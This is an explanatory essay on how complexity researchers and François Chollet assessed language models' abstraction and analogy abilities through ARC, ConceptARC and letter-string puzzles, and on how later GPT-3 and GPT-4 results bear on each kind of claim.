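# Complexity researchers' claims about the limits of language models, and how reasoning models tested them

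## The researchers, the claims and the kinds of test

A language model is a neural network that learns to predict text. Between 2019 and 2023, as these models grew from research tools into products like ChatGPT, several groups of scientists argued that AI systems, and language models in particular, lacked abilities basic to human thought. The models wrote fluently and passed professional exams, but according to these scientists, they struggled to see what a few examples had in common, apply an idea to an unfamiliar case, or solve a familiar problem when a rule changed. Much of the evidence came from puzzles that most adults find easy. In September 2024 OpenAI released o1, the first widely used reasoning model, which writes out its reasoning at length before it answers. Researchers then began testing the new models on the old puzzles or similar ones.

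### Who the skeptics are

Many of the claims came from the Santa Fe Institute, a small private research centre in New Mexico. A group made up mostly of scientists from Los Alamos National Laboratory founded it in 1984 to study complex systems. These systems, such as brains, cities and ant colonies, have many interacting parts, and their behaviour is hard to predict from the parts alone.

Melanie Mitchell, a computer scientist and professor at the institute, connects that field with puzzles for AI. She studied under Douglas Hofstadter, who wrote *Gödel, Escher, Bach*, and together they built Copycat, a program that solved small analogy puzzles made of letters. Hofstadter based the design partly on ant colonies and the chemistry of cells, as Mitchell recounts in *Abstraction and Analogy-Making in Artificial Intelligence* (2021). Mitchell had therefore worked on how a machine might make analogies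 for decades before anyone tested a language model on them. Her website still lists abstraction, analogy-making and reasoning, in people and in machines, as her main interests.

David Krakauer, the Santa Fe Institute's president since 2015, is an evolutionary theorist who studies the evolution of intelligence on earth, according to his World Economic Forum profile. Arseny Moskvichev, a cognitive scientist, joined the institute as a postdoctoral fellow in summer 2022. The institute announced that he would work with Mitchell on how to measure abstraction and analogy-making in AI systems. Martha Lewis, Mitchell's co-author on two studies of analogy in language models, works at the University of Amsterdam. Lewis has a doctorate in complexity sciences from Bristol, according to a University of Oxford biography.

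François Chollet calls himself a software engineer and AI researcher on his website, and programmers know him best for Keras, a library for building neural networks. He is not a complexity scientist, but he is included here because in 2019 he published the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC), a set of coloured-grid puzzles in which the solver must infer a rule from a few examples. The Santa Fe group adopted ARC, and *The ConceptARC Benchmark* (Moskvichev, Odouard and Mitchell, 2023) presented the group's own set of easier puzzles in the same format.

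Researchers outside Santa Fe independently reached similar findings. The most important study here is *Reasoning or Reciting?* (2023), by Wu, Qiu and colleagues at MIT and Boston University. They took eleven familiar tasks, changed one assumption in each, and measured how far the models' scores fell. Later accounts tend to confuse this research with the Santa Fe work and credit Mitchell and Krakauer with experiments they did not do.

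"Skeptic" describes these researchers only loosely. Mitchell and Krakauer (2022) set out the arguments on both sides in *The Debate Over Understanding in AI's Large Language Models*. They held that the systems of the time lacked humanlike understanding, but granted that the largest models showed "limited sparks" of the missing abilities and thought such systems might have a new, nonhuman kind of understanding. Doubt was common in the field. They cite a 2022 survey of 480 researchers in language processing. Of those who replied, 51% agreed and 49% disagreed that a model trained only on text could, given enough data and computing power, understand language in some non-trivial sense.

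### How the two kinds of model work

A language model starts as a network with billions of adjustable numbers, called parameters. To train it, developers hide part of a passage, have the network guess the hidden part, and adjust the parameters to make the right answer a little more likely. They repeat this across a large share of the web and many books. Mitchell and Krakauer describe the result as a complex statistical model of how words and phrases go together. Developers usually then train the network a second time so that it follows instructions. To produce an answer, the model generates one word or piece of a word, adds it to the text so far, and runs again on the longer text.

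That last detail explains why writing out intermediate steps helps a language model. Anything the model has already written becomes part of its input, so it can write down a partial result and use it later. By 2023 researchers were encouraging this by adding "Let's think step by step" to the question. Wu and colleagues ran their tests both with and without that sentence.

A reasoning model is a language model trained to write out its working before it answers. Developers have the model generate many attempts at problems whose answers a program can check, mostly in mathematics and coding. Training then makes the kinds of working that led to right answers more likely. This is reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from a score instead of from examples to copy. The finished model may write thousands of words of working, in which it can try a method, find a mistake and start over.

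The difference matters for the older results. Wu and colleagues guessed that a person given an unfamiliar version of a task would do worse in a hurry but could get it right with enough time, and they conceded in a footnote that their own tests may not have given the models enough room to work. They could reply that giving GPT-4 up to sixteen worked examples in arithmetic had narrowed the gap between familiar and unfamiliar versions, but much of it remained. Still, a model trained to work at length tests that objection far better than a few extra examples do, and nobody outside the laboratories had such a model in 2023.

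### Abstraction, analogy and changed rules

Abstraction means representing what several cases have in common while leaving out their particular details. Mitchell explains it with the word "bridge". People who know the Golden Gate Bridge also understand a bridge loan, the bridge of a song and an attempt to bridge the gender gap, and they can see that a leg stretched from couch to coffee table forms a bridge. The image-recognition software of 2021 could label a photograph of a bridge but did not understand these other uses of the idea.

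Making an analogy means applying a relation found in one case to another. Someone who answers a friend's story with "the same thing happened to me" is making an analogy, even if the two events look nothing alike. In Mitchell's account, people extend concepts to new cases by making analogies, which is why the words "concept" and "analogy" so often appear together in this literature.

Hofstadter's letter-string puzzles reduce this to a few characters. If abc changes to abd, what does ijk change to? Most people say ijl, because the last letter moved one place along the alphabet. The string ppqqrrss is a little harder because the solver has to treat each pair of letters as a unit, and the natural answer is ppqqrrtt. With xyz the rule fails because no letter follows z, so the solver has to decide what "doing the same thing" would mean.

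Mitchell admits that puzzles this artificial may not capture what people do when they make analogies in real life. She still prefers them because their designer can say exactly what knowledge a solver needs. A question about the real world means more to the person who wrote it than to the machine, which can lead that person to overrate the machine's answer.

A counterfactual task is a familiar task with one assumption changed. In ordinary base 10, for example, 35 + 26 is 61. In base 9, which uses only the digits 0 to 8, 5 + 6 is one nine plus two, so we write 2, carry 1 and get 62. The method of adding columns and carrying is the same in both. Wu and colleagues write a task as a function f<sub>w</sub>: X → Y, which maps an input x to an output y under conditions w. For addition, w includes the number base. They keep the task f fixed and compare a model's accuracy under the usual conditions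 with its accuracy under altered ones. If both versions are equally hard, a large drop suggests that the model learned base-10 addition more than addition in general. But they concede that there may be no objective measure of difficulty, and that base 9 could be slightly harder because its sums can have more digits.

The altered version only has to be rarer than the standard one, not completely new to the model. The web has pages on base 9, for example.

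The word "counterfactual" has an older and more common use, in questions about what would have happened, such as whether a window would have broken if the ball had missed it. Those questions change one event and keep the rules of the world, whereas a counterfactual task changes a rule. Wu and colleagues note an informal kinship, since swapping base 10 for base 9 resembles the interventions that researchers on causation study. But a good score on one is little evidence of ability at the other. They cite work from the same year in which newer models had improved at "what if" questions about events, while their own tests still showed GPT-4's scores dropping under changed rules. The skeptics also use both senses. When Mitchell and Krakauer list reasoning "counterfactually" among the things that people's mental models allow, they mean reasoning about causes and events, so base-9 arithmetic has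 no bearing on that statement.

### Four kinds of statement that people later call predictions

Suppose a researcher gives a language model, Model X, 100 puzzles about who sits next to whom at a round table, and it solves 12. The statement "Model X solved 12 of 100 seating puzzles" describes a measured failure of a current system. Only evidence that the measurement was faulty can refute it, such as a scoring error, a garbled question, or a rerun in which Model X solves 60. If a newer model solves all 100, the statement is out of date but still true.

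A forecast is a claim about systems that do not exist yet, such as "No language model will solve 90 of these puzzles before 2026." A single model that solves 90 in time would refute it. Without the date, the forecast could still be refuted but never confirmed. Conditions also make a forecast harder to test. In 2024 TIME's *Francois Chollet* profile reported his argument that feeding ever more data and computing power to language models would not, on its own, produce artificial general intelligence (roughly, AI as broadly capable as a person). Reasoning models have had a further kind of training, so Chollet's defenders and critics can cite the same score and disagree about whether more data and computing power alone produced it.

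An explanation is a claim about why the failure happened, such as "Model X fails because it memorised common seating plans and has no notion of 'next to'." Evidence against it has to be about causes. Perhaps Model X does no better on common plans than on strange ones. Or perhaps it solves nearly everything once the researcher presents the plan more clearly, in which case it had the concept but had trouble reading the plan. Success by another model, Model Y, is weaker evidence, because the explanation might still be right about Model X. It counts for more when the explanation appeals to something every language model shares. For example, Lewis's project description at NIAS, the Netherlands Institute for Advanced Study, attributes the failures of language models largely to "shallow pattern matching". That claim covers all language models, so a strong result from any of them is a problem for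 it. Wu and colleagues made a narrower claim. They attributed the drop in scores to the tested models' overfitting, meaning that those models had learned the usual version of a task too specifically.

The remaining kind sets a standard for what success would prove, for example "A model that solves 95 seating puzzles, including ones with oddly shaped tables, has grasped 'next to'." A system that passes by a trick would refute this, but a failing score would not. Mitchell and Krakauer describe a real case in which BERT, an early language model, came close to human performance on a test of whether a statement fits an argument. Another group then noticed that certain words, including "not", helped to give away the right choice. When they altered the questions to remove the clue, BERT's score fell to roughly the level of guessing.

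The Santa Fe papers contain two conflicting standards, and Mitchell co-wrote both. In the ConceptARC paper, Moskvichev and colleagues wrote that if a system does well on many varied examples of one concept, that is "strong evidence" that it has understood the concept in a way that generalises. Mitchell and Krakauer had already warned that with models this large, any test of the usual kind might contain hidden regularities that permit a near-perfect score without humanlike understanding. No score would persuade someone who fully accepts that warning. They would need to see how the model reached its answers, which is the sort of method Mitchell and Krakauer called for. The ConceptARC standard is more useful for checking claims against later results, because it specifies in advance a result that ought to change a skeptic's mind.

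Statements also drift from one kind to another as people repeat them. In Quanta Magazine's *Are We Thinking Correctly About AI Intelligence?* (2026), an observation about one system had come, over five years, to sound like a prediction about all of them. In about 2021 Mitchell had discussed a program that played an Atari game brilliantly but had to relearn it when someone shifted the paddle by a few pixels. She said then that these machines did not seem able to transfer their brilliance to anything they had not trained on. In July 2026 the mathematician Steven Strogatz read the remark back to her and asked whether it was still true. She answered that the program was built for one game and was not a language model. That is correct, but her original remark referred to "these machines" in general, so Strogatz had reason to ask.

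Between 2019 and 2023, the skeptics mostly published measured failures and explanations for them. They made fewer forecasts and usually hedged them. Mitchell saw "little hope" of anything like human-level AI unless systems first master core knowledge, the basic grasp of objects, number and space that people are thought to have from infancy. Wu and colleagues thought it unlikely that a better-worded question would close the gap completely. Neither forecast gave a date. Jacob Browning and Yann LeCun made the boldest forecast in this literature, that a system trained on language alone will never approximate human intelligence, even if it is trained until the heat death of the universe. That forecast is sometimes attributed to Santa Fe researchers because Mitchell and Krakauer quote it.

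## 2019 to 2021: the claims before ChatGPT

The earliest of these claims was mostly about games. In the late 2010s, AI laboratories pitted their programs against top players of Go, StarCraft and the online battle game Dota 2, and some presented the matches as steps toward general intelligence. In *On the Measure of Intelligence*, Chollet (2019) argued that the matches measured the wrong thing. OpenAI's Dota 2 program, Five, beat top human players after training on 45,000 years of play. But it could handle only 16 of the game's more than 100 characters, and once the public could play against it, people who were not champions took only days to find reliable ways to win.

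### Chollet's definition of intelligence

Chollet complained that a developer can produce skill at any task known in advance, either by writing a human's solution into the program or by giving it more practice. He describes a lookup table that stores situations with a good response to each, and handles a new situation by copying the response to the nearest stored one. With unlimited practice data, such a table could master any video game, but it would be useless at a different game, and nobody would learn anything about intelligence from building it. Chollet thought that the deep learning systems of 2019 (neural networks with many layers) worked in much the same way. They could handle small variations on their training data, which he called local generalization, but not situations their developers had failed to foresee, which would take broad generalization. He allowed that later methods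 derived from deep learning might do better, but he did not think that winning another game would show it.

He therefore defined intelligence as "skill-acquisition efficiency", or how efficiently a system turns what it already knows and what it experiences into skill at new tasks. In simplified symbols:

intelligence = average over tasks of [ S × G ÷ (P + E) ]

- S is the skill the system reaches on a task.
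- G is the generalization difficulty, or how far the test goes beyond what the training called for.
- P stands for priors, the relevant knowledge the system starts with.
- E stands for experience, the relevant new information it receives during training.

In an invented example, two systems reach the same skill, S = 1, on a task with G = 0.6, and both start with P = 0.1. The first needs E = 0.2 to get there, so it scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.2) = 2, while the second needs E = 0.5 and scores 0.6 ÷ (0.1 + 0.5) = 1. The first is twice as intelligent by this measure. Chollet's full formula also weights each task by how much we value it, and averages over the courses of training a system might go through.

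Chollet puts G, P and E on one scale by measuring each against the length of the shortest program that solves the task. If the system's starting knowledge would let someone write that program in 90% of its full length, P is 0.1. G is the share of the program that someone would still have to write if given both the starting system and the shortest program that performs perfectly in training. One of his examples has two training points on a line, with −0.75 labelled "false" and 0.15 labelled "true". The short rule "true if above zero" fits both points but fails on a test point at −0.1, which is labelled "true". A longer program that stores the training points and copies the label of the nearest one gets the test point right. A task like this has a G above zero because the simplest rule that worked in training fails on the test.

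Nobody can calculate this score for a real system, since no general method exists for finding the shortest program that does a job. Chollet hoped only for approximations, and he advised comparing systems with similar priors because measuring prior knowledge in full would be impractical. That advice is hard to follow with a language model, because only the part of its web training that helps with a new puzzle counts as prior knowledge, and the size of that part is hard to estimate. The formula also doesn't penalize a system for using more computing power, although Chollet listed that as a possible addition. So a high score on a puzzle test, even one Chollet designed, would not settle how intelligent a language model is in his sense.

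### How ARC works

Chollet designed ARC so that neither built-in solutions nor extra practice would help much. Each of its 1,000 puzzles has its own rule. He avoided generating them with a single program because a developer could figure out how that program worked. He published 400 puzzles for training and another 400 for evaluation, and kept 200 private.

The puzzles are supposed to require only core knowledge. Chollet took the idea from developmental psychology, which identifies four systems of it, and each has a counterpart in the grids:

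- **Objects.** Touching squares of one colour form a single thing, which persists when something covers part of it and may move until it hits something else.
- **Goals.** A line may seem to head for a target, turning at obstacles on the way.
- **Number.** The solver may have to count shapes or find the most common one, with quantities up to about ten.
- **Geometry.** Rules may involve symmetry, rotation, or being inside or outside a boundary.

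Words, arrows and pictures of real things do not appear, since people have to learn those.

A puzzle has on average 3.3 solved examples, each with an input grid and an output grid, and usually one new input. Grids can be as large as 30 by 30 squares and use up to ten colours. The solver gets three tries to build the new output from scratch, including choosing its height and width, and every square must be correct.

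Here is a miniature puzzle modelled on one in Chollet's paper. R is red, B is blue and a dot is an empty square.

```
Example 1
R . . . B        . . . R B
. . . . .   →    . . . . .

Example 2
. R .            . . .
. . .       →    . . .
. . .            . R .
. B .            . B .

Test
. . . . . .
B . . . R R   →   ?
. . . . . .
```

In both examples the red object slides toward the blue one until they touch. In the test the red object is two squares wide and has to slide left, which it does in neither example, so the middle row of the answer is B R R followed by three empty squares. A solver could also infer the rule "turn the square next to the blue object red, and clear any other red squares". That rule fits both examples, but on the test it leaves only one red square. To prefer the intended answer, the solver has to see the two red squares as one object that keeps its shape when it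 moves.

Chollet reported that people could solve all of ARC, but his evidence was thin. At least one of three people with high IQs had solved each puzzle, and he had not yet tested a larger sample. He wrote that he knew of no machine learning method, deep learning included, that seemed able to tackle ARC, because each puzzle gives very few examples and the evaluation puzzles do not appear in the training set. He published no score for any program, so this claim rested on his expert judgement.

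The first measurement came in 2020, when the competition website Kaggle ran a three-month contest on hidden ARC puzzles. Mitchell reported that the best entries solved about 20% of the puzzles with three tries at each, and Chollet told her that none used an approach likely to generalize. Reasoning models later scored far higher.

Chollet expected progress to come from program synthesis, in which software searches for a short program that turns every example input into its output. The developer would first have to write a small programming language with core knowledge built in. He said a human-level ARC solver would let people program an AI to do a wide range of tasks that normally need human intelligence by showing it a handful of demonstrations. But he called these claims "highly speculative" and said they might be completely wrong, especially if ARC had shortcuts he had not foreseen. He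 compared them to hopes in the 1970s that progress on chess would lead to broader abilities. He admitted that nobody had checked whether ARC scores predicted anything outside ARC.

### Copycat and the letter strings

Mitchell came to abstraction through letter-string puzzles that Hofstadter introduced in the early 1980s. She became his research assistant at MIT in 1983, followed him to the University of Michigan a year later, and wrote the program Copycat as her doctoral project. They worked on it for six years, according to Quanta Magazine's *The Computer Scientist Training AI to Think With Analogies* (2021), and designed it to find insightful analogies "in a psychologically realistic way".

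Each letter-string problem is a tiny situation with objects, relations between them and an event, such as abc changing to abd. To do "the same thing" to another string, the solver often has to substitute one idea for another, such as treating each pair in ppqqrrss as a single letter. The string srqp runs backwards through the alphabet, so "next letter" may have to become "previous letter", which gives srqo. Hofstadter called these substitutions conceptual slippages, and he thought that people make them all the time in ordinary analogies. Letter strings were a way to study slippages in isolation, because the solver needs to know little beyond the order of the alphabet.

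Copycat has a network of concepts, such as "successor" and "group", and a workspace where it builds its reading of the strings. Many small processes, which Mitchell calls agents, run in the workspace at once. One might detect that two neighbouring letters are the same and propose a group. The concept "group" then becomes more active, which triggers more agents to look for groups elsewhere. Others propose links between the strings, for example between the c in abc and the ss at the end of ppqqrrss. A number called the temperature tracks how coherent the whole reading is. While it is high, the agents act mostly at random and often undo each other's work. As a coherent reading forms, the temperature falls and the program settles on an answer.

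This design reflected one side of a dispute about what analogy involves. A rival program, the Structure-Mapping Engine, takes two situations that a person or another program has already described in logical statements and looks for the best match between them. Mitchell objected that this leaves out much of the work of making an analogy. When Joe Biden called himself a "bridge" to a future generation of leaders, listeners had to decide what "bridge" meant in that sentence before they could compare him to one. Copycat describes the strings and matches them at the same time, and each process affects the other.

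Copycat solved a wide range of the puzzles, and in Mitchell's surveys its preferred answers largely matched people's, but she said it fell far short of what people can do with letter strings. She had built its concepts by hand, and it could not learn new ones. So when she later tested a language model on these puzzles, she had no machine with human ability to compare it with, though she had decades of experience with what makes them hard.

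### GPT-3 on letter strings

GPT-3, which OpenAI released in 2020, was one of the largest language models of its time. When Mitchell first tried it on a few letter strings, it did very badly, and she "gleefully" said so on Twitter. Several people told her to put spaces between the letters, because GPT-3 reads text in chunks that can hold several letters. With spaces, it began to get the answers right. She joked that "Copycat is toast", and prominent users cited her informal tests as proof that GPT-3 had humanlike abilities.

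She thought her scattered trials justified no such conclusion, so she ran a more systematic set. Mitchell, in *Can GPT-3 Make Analogies?*, describes giving the model each prompt five times, since its answers vary from run to run. Most prompts included one or more solved puzzles before the one GPT-3 had to answer. These are some of the results:

| Puzzle | Answer Mitchell was looking for | Trials in which GPT-3 gave it |
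|---|---|---|
| Three letters, after one solved example | i j l | 5 of 5 |
| Six letters, after two solved examples | r s t u v x | 0 of 5 |
| Seven letters, after three solved examples | e f g h i j l | 5 of 5 |
| Three pairs, after one solved example | m m n n p p | 5 of 5 |
| Four pairs, after one solved example | q q r r s s u u | 2 of 5 |
| Letters in groups of four, after three solved examples | r r r r s s s s u u u u | 0 of 5 |
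| Group sizes 1, 2, 3 become 1, 2, 4 | j y y q q q q | 0 of 5 |
| Growing runs: s, then st, then stu | s s t s t u v | 5 of 5 |
| The same idea in a longer string | e e f e f g e f g h i | 4 of 5 |

GPT-3's mix of successes and failures is hard to explain. It handled the growing runs, which look difficult, and applied the idea to a longer string. Yet it failed on letters in groups of four after seeing three solved examples. Without a solved example it could not do any of the puzzles, and in one trial it replied, "It's a trick question."

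Mitchell called GPT-3's performance mixed, and "often impressive and surprising". Her main objection was that GPT-3 needed solved examples, which she thought defeated the purpose, because people adapt what they know to a new situation without first studying solved analogies. She also suspected that GPT-3 might be continuing a pattern in the answers while ignoring the change from abc to abd, but said she had not tested this. She ended with an "intuition" that robust humanlike analogy would need something quite different from GPT-3's statistical approach.

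Her results don't fully support that intuition. Five runs of one prompt measure how consistently GPT-3 handled one puzzle, but they are little evidence about other puzzles of the same type. Even on that puzzle, a model that is right 40% of the time will miss all five trials about 8% of the time. GPT-3 may also have failed without examples because OpenAI had not yet trained it to follow instructions, so it needed a solved example to show it what sort of text should come next. The trouble with the spaces had already shown that GPT-3 could fail a puzzle because of how someone typed it.

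### Mitchell's two papers of 2021

In her February 2021 review of abstraction and analogy in AI, Mitchell concluded that no current system was "anywhere close" to forming humanlike abstractions or analogies. She surveyed other people's programs rather than running new experiments. Her most telling case involved Raven's Progressive Matrices, an intelligence test from the 1930s. Each problem is a three-by-three grid of figures with one missing, and the test-taker picks the missing figure from eight choices.

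Neural networks need far more practice problems than the original test contains, so researchers wrote programs to generate them. One group produced a set of 70,000 called RAVEN. College students got about 84% right, and the group's best network got 60%. Hu and colleagues then noticed that each wrong choice in RAVEN was a copy of the right answer with one feature changed, such as its shape or size. A solver could therefore find the right answer by picking the most common shape, size and so on among the eight choices. Hu and colleagues trained a network on the choices alone, without the puzzles, and it scored about 90%.

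Mitchell therefore wanted people to write the test problems, keep them hidden and replace them regularly. Solvers should have little or no practice on the same kind of problem, and should construct answers instead of choosing them. Each concept should appear in many variations, and the same system should face several kinds of puzzle. ARC already met several of these conditions, and she called it promising. The proposal about variations anticipates ConceptARC, which her group published two years later.

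Two months after the review, Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, asked why experts kept predicting humanlike AI too soon. She blamed four mistaken assumptions:

- Progress on a narrow task is progress toward general intelligence.
- Whatever people find hard, machines will find hard too.
- Words such as "read", "learn" and "understand" mean the same for programs as for people. Test names can mislead in the same way, since a high score on a "reading comprehension" test may not show that a program comprehends what it reads.
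- Intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine could have it without a body or emotions.

Mitchell uses GPT-3 as an example of the first assumption in the paper, because people had called it a "step toward general intelligence". She quotes an old joke that, by this kind of reasoning, the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress toward landing on the moon.

The joke is a fair objection to a bad inference, but it doesn't show how far GPT-3 was from general intelligence. GPT-3 might have been a step toward it even if nobody in 2021 had good grounds for saying so. Mitchell wrote that researchers still disagreed over whether larger networks and more data would produce understanding, or whether something more fundamental was missing. This was more cautious than her intuition of the year before. Her one forecast was that AI would probably keep alternating between "springs" of optimism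 and "winters" of lost funding. She gave no date for the next winter, and it had not come by late 2026.

Mitchell made her remark to Strogatz about transfer in the 19 April 2021 episode of Quanta Magazine's podcast *The Joy of x*. She was talking about Atari-playing programs, not language models, and the remark would have fit GPT-3 poorly. In her own trials eight months earlier, GPT-3 had solved some letter-string problems after one or a few examples in the prompt, without retraining. She found that its transfer was unreliable, which is a different weakness from the Atari player's.

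### The claims, sorted by kind

The table quotes the main claims of these years and names the systems they were about. A "reported failure" is a statement about systems that existed at the time.

| Claim | Author and year | Systems concerned | Kind of statement |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC "cannot be meaningfully approached by current machine learning techniques" | Chollet, 2019 | All machine learning of the time | Reported failure, with no published test |
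| Deep learning models "are local-generalization systems" | Chollet, 2019 | Deep learning of the time | Explanation |
| A human-level ARC solver would mean "the ability to program an AI from demonstrations alone" | Chollet, 2019 | Any future system | Standard for success |
| "GPT-3 cannot perform zero-shot analogy-making in this domain" (zero-shot means without solved examples) | Mitchell, 2020 | GPT-3 | Reported failure, measured on a few puzzles |
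| For robust humanlike analogy, "something quite different is needed" | Mitchell, 2020 | Language models like GPT-3 | Forecast, undated and offered as an intuition |
| "No current AI system is anywhere close" to humanlike abstraction | Mitchell, 2021 | All AI of the time | Reported failure, from a survey of others' results |
| "Little hope" of human-level AI unless systems master core knowledge | Mitchell, 2021 | Future systems | Forecast, undated and conditional |
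| Deep learning systems "are susceptible to shortcut learning" | Mitchell, 2021 | Deep learning of the time | Explanation |
| "The AI cycle of springs and winters is likely to continue" | Mitchell, 2021 | The AI field | Forecast, undated |
| Machines don't seem "able to transfer their brilliance" | Mitchell, quoted by Quanta Magazine, 2021 | Atari-playing programs | Reported failure |

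## 2022 to 2023: GPT-4 on simple concept puzzles

In 2021 Mitchell had asked for tests that present each concept in many variations. A year later she and Victor Odouard, also at the Santa Fe Institute, tried this on existing programs in *Evaluating Understanding on Conceptual Abstraction Benchmarks* (Odouard and Mitchell, 2022). A person who understands the concept of a barrier can see what a chain-link fence, a high price, an entrance exam and an import tariff have in common. So when a person solves one puzzle about a concept, we expect them to solve others. Odouard and Mitchell thought that people wrongly expect the same of machines, because a program may have found the right answer by a shortcut, as when an image classifier recognises cows by the landscape behind them.

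The usual way of testing models tends to miss their reliance on shortcuts. Developers split one set of examples at random into a training set and a test set, so a shortcut that works on one usually works on the other. Odouard and Mitchell proposed picking a concept and writing new problems that use it in as many different ways as possible.

They first trained two published neural networks on 30,000 problems from RAVEN, the computer-generated version of Raven's intelligence test. On 10,000 more problems of the same kind, the networks scored 73% and 89%. Then they wrote 210 problems about sameness and 80 about progression, in which something grows or shrinks along each row. The weaker network fell to 49% on sameness and 44% on progression, and the stronger one to 62% and 68%. The stronger network could handle a row in which the colour stayed the same, for example, but failed when each inner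 shape matched the shape around it.

Guessing among eight choices would score 12.5%, so both networks had learned something about these concepts. Odouard and Mitchell had no human scores on the new problems, though they judged that people would find them fairly easy. But the drop shows that 89% on the standard test overstated how widely the better network could apply "the same".

They also tested the program that came second in the 2020 Kaggle contest on ARC. It had solved ARC puzzles about top and bottom and about boundaries, so they wrote variations on both. With three guesses at each, it solved 4 of 14 about top and bottom and 1 of 12 about boundaries. They used these small numbers only to illustrate the method.

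### ConceptARC

Moskvichev and colleagues turned the method into a full test in 2023. They chose 16 concepts that occur in Chollet's puzzles and wrote ten new puzzles for each by hand, with three test grids per puzzle, for a total of 480 items. In one puzzle about sameness, the solver keeps only the objects that have the same shape. In another, the solver keeps the lines that run in the same direction. In a third, a grey line divides the grid in two, and the solver copies both halves if they are identical but only the left half if they differ. A trick that works on one of these puzzles probably won't work on the others.

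The group deliberately made its puzzles easier than those in Chollet's ARC. Many ARC puzzles are hard even for people, and a test that machines almost always fail can hide progress.

The researchers recruited 482 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, two websites that pay people for short tasks. Most participants saw 17 puzzles, displayed as coloured grids, and had three tries at each. The researchers excluded 55 people who gave empty or nonsensical explanations (such as "Nice") and 12 who failed at least two of the very simple puzzles included to check attention. That left 415 participants, with typically 8 to 14 attempting each test grid. The study needed some screening because participants could finish faster by pretending to fail than by trying, but this means the scores describe people who made an effort.

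The machines were the top two programs from the Kaggle contest and GPT-4, which OpenAI had released that March. The winning program has 142 hand-written grid operations, such as rotating a grid or picking out the largest object, and searches for a chain of them that turns every example input into its output. GPT-4 received each grid as rows of numbers, with a different number for each colour, and also had three guesses.

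The table gives the percentage of items solved for each concept. The last column comes from a follow-up that November, *Comparing Humans, GPT-4, and GPT-4V On Abstraction and Reasoning Tasks*, in which Mitchell, Palmarini and Moskvichev (2023) gave GPT-4 a more detailed prompt.

| Concept | People | Contest winner | GPT-4, simple prompt | GPT-4, detailed prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Above and below | 90 | 70 | 23 | 50 |
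| Centre | 94 | 50 | 33 | 37 |
| Clean up | 97 | 50 | 20 | 43 |
| Complete shape | 85 | 47 | 23 | 47 |
| Copy | 94 | 23 | 23 | 37 |
| Count | 88 | 60 | 13 | 27 |
| Extend to boundary | 93 | 77 | 7 | 20 |
| Extract objects | 86 | 43 | 3 | 13 |
| Filled and not filled | 96 | 73 | 17 | 27 |
| Horizontal and vertical | 91 | 43 | 27 | 33 |
| Inside and outside | 91 | 57 | 10 | 30 |
| Move to boundary | 91 | 37 | 20 | 23 |
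| Order | 83 | 27 | 27 | 27 |
| Same and different | 88 | 53 | 17 | 23 |
| Top and bottom, 2D | 95 | 60 | 23 | 60 |
| Top and bottom, 3D | 93 | 50 | 20 | 30 |

Overall, people solved 91% of the puzzles, the contest winner 52%, and GPT-4 19% with the simple prompt. Moskvichev and colleagues called GPT-4's performance impressive for a system not designed for such puzzles, but they took the machines' low scores as evidence of "a failure to develop the abstractions that ARC is meant to test".

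The scores alone don't establish that explanation. The contest winner beat GPT-4 by 70 percentage points on extending lines to a boundary, yet the researchers did not credit it with a concept of boundaries. Its author wrote, "I don't feel like my solution itself brings us closer to AGI." If a program can score well without having a concept, GPT-4 could have scored poorly for some reason other than lacking one.

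Moskvichev and colleagues found that many human errors were near misses. One participant, who had to copy an object into a blue rectangle, did so but deleted the original. The researchers counted the answer as wrong but credited the person with understanding the idea. They found the machines' errors harder to interpret. It is rarely possible to tell from a wrong GPT-4 grid whether the model had the right idea and made a mistake in carrying it out.

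### Better prompts and pictures

Mitchell and her co-authors wrote the follow-up because they saw two weaknesses in the first study. Its simple prompt might not have explained the task well enough, and people had seen pictures while GPT-4 had received only text.

The new prompt told GPT-4 to look for a single rule, listed ideas that might matter, such as counting, symmetry and containment, and included a solved puzzle. The human participants had started with two practice puzzles, so the solved example made the comparison fairer. GPT-4's overall score rose to 33%. (The simple prompt had reached 25% at a setting that makes the model's answers more random.) On flat top-and-bottom puzzles, the score rose from 23% to 60%. The low scores in the first study were therefore partly due to the prompt, much as GPT-3's early failures on letter strings were partly due to spacing. GPT-4 still scored far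 below people's 91%, and Mitchell and colleagues concluded that it "lacks basic abstract reasoning abilities tested by this corpus", which is too strong a claim about a model that solved a third of the puzzles.

The objection about text is harder to deal with. Here are two grids in the form GPT-4 received, each containing one line three squares long:

```
Vertical line      Horizontal line
0 3 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0
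0 3 0 0 0          0 3 3 3 0
0 3 0 0 0          0 0 0 0 0
```

A person looking at coloured squares sees a line whether it is horizontal or vertical. A language model gets the rows one after another, so the horizontal line appears as 3 3 3, while four zeros separate each part of the vertical line from the next. The model has to work out which numbers belong together before it can apply any rule to them. A wrong answer might therefore mean that the model had trouble finding the objects rather than understanding the concept.

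In *LLMs and the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2023) at the University of Toronto tested GPT-4 on ARC puzzles with clearly horizontal or vertical objects, along with rotated copies of them. Rotating a puzzle doesn't change its concept, but GPT-4 did much worse when the objects were vertical. In another experiment, GPT-4 solved 13 of 50 easy ARC puzzles from plain text, and 23 when the researchers added a description of the objects in each grid, produced by a separate program.

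The gain was large, though 27 of the 50 puzzles remained unsolved. It is unclear how much of it came from help with perception. Deciding what counts as an object is often part of an ARC puzzle, and Chollet lists it as core knowledge, so the separate program did some of the work the puzzles are meant to test. Xu and colleagues had also picked these 50 puzzles because the program could solve them, so its way of dividing grids into objects suited them unusually well.

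Mitchell has argued that text can also make a puzzle easier. In 2022 the psychologist Taylor Webb and colleagues tested GPT-3 on a version of Raven's test that used numbers instead of shapes. Mitchell told MIT Technology Review that this removed the visual part of the problem (Heaven 2023, *Large language models aren't people*).

Testing with images seemed the obvious way to settle the matter, and by November 2023 OpenAI had released GPT-4V, a version of GPT-4 that accepts them. Mitchell and colleagues gave it the 48 very simple puzzles that had served as attention checks. People, including those later excluded from the main study, had solved 95% of these. GPT-4 solved 69% from text, and GPT-4V solved 25% from images. When the prompt included a solved example, GPT-4V solved 23%, and its wrong answers sometimes contained details from the example.

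Switching from text to pictures did not help GPT-4. But the result doesn't answer the objection about perception, because the grids were even harder for the model to perceive as images than as text. GPT-4V could not reliably turn a picture of a grid into text, so the researchers asked it only to describe the answer in words. They also marked it wrong if it found the right rule but described the grid incorrectly.

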